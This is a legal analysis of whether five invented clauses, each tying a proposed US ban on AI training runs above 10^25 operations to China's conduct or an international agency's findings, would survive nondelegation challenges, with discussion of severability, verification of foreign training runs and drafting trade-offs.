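The clauses below are invented. Each would attach to the same rule, which carries a prison sentence: "No person may conduct a training run in the United States that uses more than 10²⁵ operations." China is the named country because much of the American debate centers on it.

- Clause A: This ban takes effect 120 days after the President publishes a finding that China has enacted, and is enforcing, a law against training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations.
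- Clause B: The President shall suspend this ban on finding that anyone in China has conducted a training run of more than 10²⁵ operations since the ban took effect.
- Clause C: The President shall suspend this ban on finding that China's limits on AI training are inadequate.
- Clause D: The President may suspend this ban for as long as the national interest requires.
- Clause E: This ban takes effect when the International AI Agency certifies that its members have stopped such training runs, and ends when the Agency certifies that a member has resumed them.

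In the table, "settled" means that a majority of the Supreme Court has upheld clauses of the same design, though none concerned AI. Every other entry is an inference. Only Harlan's opinion and the intelligible principle are law. Lamar, Gorsuch and Thomas wrote separately or in dissent, but their opinions show how a stricter Court might rule.

| Clause | Harlan | Lamar | Intelligible principle | Gorsuch | Thomas |
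|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Starts when China limits training | Valid (settled) | Valid | Valid (settled) | Probably valid | Probably valid |
| B. Lapses when China exceeds the limit | Valid (settled) | Valid | Valid (settled) | Probably valid | Probably valid |
| C. Lapses when China's limits are "inadequate" | Probably valid | Invalid | Probably valid if the Act explains the word | Probably invalid | Unclear |
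| D. President may suspend in the national interest | Unclear | Invalid | Unclear | Probably invalid | Probably invalid if the President can restore the ban |
| E. Starts or ends on an international finding | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably invalid | Start probably invalid, end unclear |

Clause A is a start clause much like the one in *The Brig Aurora*. Congress writes the ban and the President reports on another government's conduct. The ban binds people at home, but so did the tobacco inspection law in *Currin*, which also carried a prison sentence. The clause would even satisfy the New York judges in *Barto v. Himrod*, who wanted the triggering event to affect whether the law was a good idea. An American ban would achieve much more if China stopped too. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about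 six months.

The word "enforcing" is the weakest part of clause A. A President can read a Chinese statute, if China publishes it, but enforcement is a matter of degree. Counting prosecutions would not settle it, because a country whose developers all obeyed the law would have none. Lamar could still accept the clause, since the President would be judging one rule, whereas the 1890 tariff had him judge a government's whole policy. Gorsuch would want criteria. Congress could require the President to find, for example, that China has named an agency to enforce the limit, that the agency inspects every data center above a stated size, and that American officials have seen its reports.

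Clause A also leaves a President free to do nothing. Roll Call reported that in September 2026 President Trump again told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A President with that view could keep the ban from starting by never looking into Chinese law, but that would not make the clause unconstitutional.

Clause B names an event that either happened or did not, and the word "shall" leaves the President no choice after making the finding. *Field* upheld a suspension with a much vaguer trigger. The clause also avoids the timing problem in *Clinton v. City of New York*, the line-item veto case, because it counts only training runs that take place after the ban begins. If Congress combined clauses A and B but counted every run since the date of the Act, a Chinese run from before China passed its own law could cancel the American ban on its first day.

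The outcome for clause C depends on what "inadequate" means. Harlan treated "unreasonable" as a fact the President could find, so he would probably treat "inadequate" the same way. Under the present test, a court would look for the meaning in the rest of the Act, as Kagan did with "sufficient" in the case about the phone and internet subsidy fund. If the Act's only aim were to stop every country from training models above the limit, China's measures would be inadequate when they failed to prevent such training. But if the Act also aimed to protect jobs, American competitiveness and national security, a President could call almost any Chinese policy inadequate on one ground or another. Hughes objected to a list of aims like that in the hot oil case. Kagan also requires Congress to give more guidance when it grants more power, which would count against clause C because the ban covers a whole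 industry.

Thomas's position on clauses C and D is hard to predict. He thinks only the legislature should make rules that take away life, liberty or property. A President who suspends a ban gives developers back a freedom that Congress had removed, so Thomas might see no delegation of core legislative power. But clause D lets the President decide how long the suspension lasts. Thomas would probably object to that, because Americans again face prison for the same work when the suspension ends, and the date depends only on the President's view of the national interest.

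The closest precedent for clause D is the 1806 law that let the President keep a ban on British goods suspended if the public interest required it. That law concerned imports, and the President's power under it expired in December 1807. Harlan's opinion supports both sides, because he relied on equally loose statutes but stressed the President's duty to act. A government lawyer could add that in 1943 the Supreme Court upheld a power to regulate radio in the "public interest" by reading the phrase in light of the whole statute. The developer's lawyer would cite *Clinton* in reply, because a President who suspended the ban a week after Congress passed it would be rejecting it.

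Clause D might still last for years because it would be hard to challenge. If the President suspended the ban, developers would have no reason to complain, and people who wanted the ban would struggle to show a personal injury. A developer could challenge the clause only while the ban was in force, and would then have to argue that the clause's flaw voids the ban too. A clause that let the President exempt individual companies would be easier to challenge, because a company that had to stop while its competitor continued would have an obvious injury.

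Neither Harlan nor Lamar considered anything like clause E, because both wrote about findings by an American President. The federal appeals court in the methyl bromide case avoided ruling on a similar question. The objection to clause E is stronger when the Agency starts the ban than when it ends it, because starting the ban could send Americans to prison over a disputed finding by foreign officials. Gorsuch's category for fact-finding covers the American executive, which clause E bypasses.

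Scher and colleagues' draft also shows a practical danger in clause E. The draft's executive council would start with two members, the United States and China, and would have to approve any "challenge inspection" of a suspected site by consensus. China could therefore block an inspection of its own data centers. If an American lapse clause depended on the result of that inspection, China could keep American developers from resuming work.

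Borrowing the agreement's definitions would also be risky. The draft lets an international technical body change definitions and methods, subject to the council's veto. If an American statute banned training runs "above the limit in the agreement," that body could change what counts as a crime in the United States. Congress can avoid both problems by writing the number into the statute and having an American official make the finding. The draft would make that finding fairly easy, because the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to the United States and China, and each would run its own verification.

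### If a court strikes out only the trigger

Suppose Congress passes the ban with clause C, and a court holds that "inadequate" gives the President too much power. The court then has to decide whether to void the whole ban or only clause C. If it voids only the clause, members who voted for a ban that would end if China cheated will have enacted one that stays in force until Congress repeals it, no matter what AI China trains.

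In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political groups challenged a federal ban on automated calls to cell phones because Congress had exempted calls to collect government debts. The Supreme Court agreed that the exemption made the law unconstitutional, but it struck out only the exemption, so the groups still could not make their calls. A developer who challenges a lapse clause could likewise win the argument and still have to stop training.

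Gorsuch, joined by Thomas on this point, objected to that remedy. He would have stopped the government from enforcing the ban against the groups, because they had won their case and the remedy gave them nothing. If a developer persuaded either justice that a lapse clause was invalid, that justice might therefore also vote to lift the ban, at least for that developer.

If a court removes the clause that starts a ban, the ban could take effect at once or never, and the layout of the Act may determine which. Clause A is separate from the ban it starts, so a court could delete the clause and leave the ban. A federal statute without a start date normally takes effect when it becomes law, so American developers would then have to stop at once, though Congress had wanted them to wait for China. In the Norland Act, the trigger and the ban share a sentence ("Beginning thirty days after the proclamation,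 no person may import"). A court would have to rewrite that sentence to save the ban, and would more probably hold that the ban could never begin.

Even with clause A, an immediate ban seems unlikely. Under the test Harlan described in *Field*, if part of a statute is invalid, the rest is also invalid if the legislature evidently would not have passed it without that part. A start clause is good evidence that Congress would not have passed the ban without it, since Congress could have begun the ban at once and chose not to.

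Congress can take most of the guesswork out by adding its own instructions. An ordinary severability clause provides that if a court strikes out one part, the rest survives. Courts usually follow such clauses, but the standard wording is a poor fit for a ban with a foreign trigger, because it points toward a permanent ban if the lapse clause falls and possibly an immediate one if the start clause does. A fallback clause can set a different result for each:

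> If a court holds the lapse clause invalid, this ban expires one year after the judgment becomes final. If a court holds the start clause invalid, this ban takes effect only when Congress passes a law to start it.

The first sentence gives Congress a year to write a better lapse clause. With this fallback, supporters of the ban need a new law to keep it, and a President who opposes the ban can veto that law. Under ordinary severability, the ban stays in force unless opponents pass a law to end it, which a President who supports the ban can veto. Another drawback of the fallback is that it gives every developer a reason to sue, because defeating the lapse clause would end the ban within a year. Under ordinary severability, a developer who wins the same case may end up with a permanent ban.

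### Proving what happened in another country

Clauses A and B are the safest in court, but clause B depends on a fact that is much harder to discover than a published edict or tariff. A training run happens inside a building that need not be large. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If it averages 40 percent of that, about 2,400 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 120 days. With cooling, the chips would draw roughly 4 megawatts. Sanders's data center bill presumes that a suitably equipped site is an AI data center at 20 megawatts, five times as much.

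Scher and colleagues think countries could find most large violations by combining methods such as tracking chips from the factory, watching power use, interviewing researchers and offering asylum to whistleblowers. They would forbid any unmonitored cluster larger than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent; 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. But they accept that satellites and other remote methods would miss some dangerous violations, and that a few researchers working on a new approach might need only ordinary hardware.

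A powerful new Chinese model would not prove a violation either, and a President who inferred one from the model's abilities alone could easily be wrong. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. If a model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations one year, a model with the same abilities might take only 10²⁵ two years later, which would be within the limit in clause B.

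Delay makes the problem worse. Suppose a Chinese company secretly begins a 120-day run, and American officials learn of it on the day it finishes. They take another 30 days to confirm the evidence, the President suspends the ban, and an American company immediately starts its own 120-day run. It finishes 150 days after the Chinese company did, a gap equal to most of the six-month American lead that Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025. Congress could shorten the delay by requiring less proof, but then a rumor might end the ban.

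American AI companies may not be neutral judges of the evidence. They know more than most officials about what it must have taken to train a foreign model, but they would profit from a finding that China had cheated. In 1824, Congress relied on evidence from foreign governments that stood to gain from it, and the Cuban duties showed how that could go wrong. An AI statute could let companies submit evidence but require the finding to rest on at least one source with nothing to gain, such as inspection records or an assessment by the intelligence agencies.

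Clause A avoids part of this difficulty because it requires only a Chinese law and evidence that China enforces it. It does not require proof that nobody in China is training a large model, which no government could supply. If neither government detects a secret project, the American ban still begins, and clause B can end the ban once the project is discovered. In the meantime, American developers might stop for months while a foreign competitor continues.

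### What safer wording costs

A fixed number such as 10²⁵ operations helps a clause in court, but the limit becomes weaker each year as developers learn to do more with fewer operations. Congress could let an agency lower the number, but that would give officials the power to enlarge a crime. A formula, such as a limit that falls by two-thirds every January, would be safer, but progress does not always follow the average. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. If another such jump occurred, the limit would be too high until Congress changed the formula.

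Naming China makes both the ban and the finding easier to defend than referring to "rival countries" would, but the law then couldn't respond if a company in another country took the lead. Scher and colleagues expect that without worldwide enforcement, a halt by the United States and China alone would hold for perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. Congress could cover more countries by setting a definite test, such as a threshold for a country's computing power, but an official would then have to estimate how much each country has, and developers could dispute the estimate.

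The word "shall" distinguishes a lapse clause from the line-item veto, but it also prevents the President from overlooking a trivial breach. Under clause B, if a Chinese university exceeded the limit by one percent because of a counting error, the American ban would end for everyone. The Act could reduce this risk with a cure period that gave China 60 days after a preliminary finding to stop the run and destroy the model, and required suspension of the ban if it did not. The President would have time to negotiate but still no choice about the result. However, a government acting in bad faith would have 60 more days to work.

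Criteria for "enforcing" have a similar drawback. A foreign government can set up the required agency, produce the required reports and tell its inspectors not to look too closely. A President who recognizes this may still have to make the finding if the Act says "shall" and the criteria are met on paper. Congress could require "effective" inspections, but that word would bring back much of the uncertainty the criteria were meant to remove.

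Leaving out clause D would reduce flexibility the most, because it is the only one of the five that covers events nobody foresaw. For example, the President might learn that China was building dangerous systems without any large training run, so clause B would never apply. Congress would then have to pass a new law to lift the ban. It could commit in advance to vote within, say, ten days of a request from the President. That would leave the decision with Congress, but it would add some delay, and the vote might fail.
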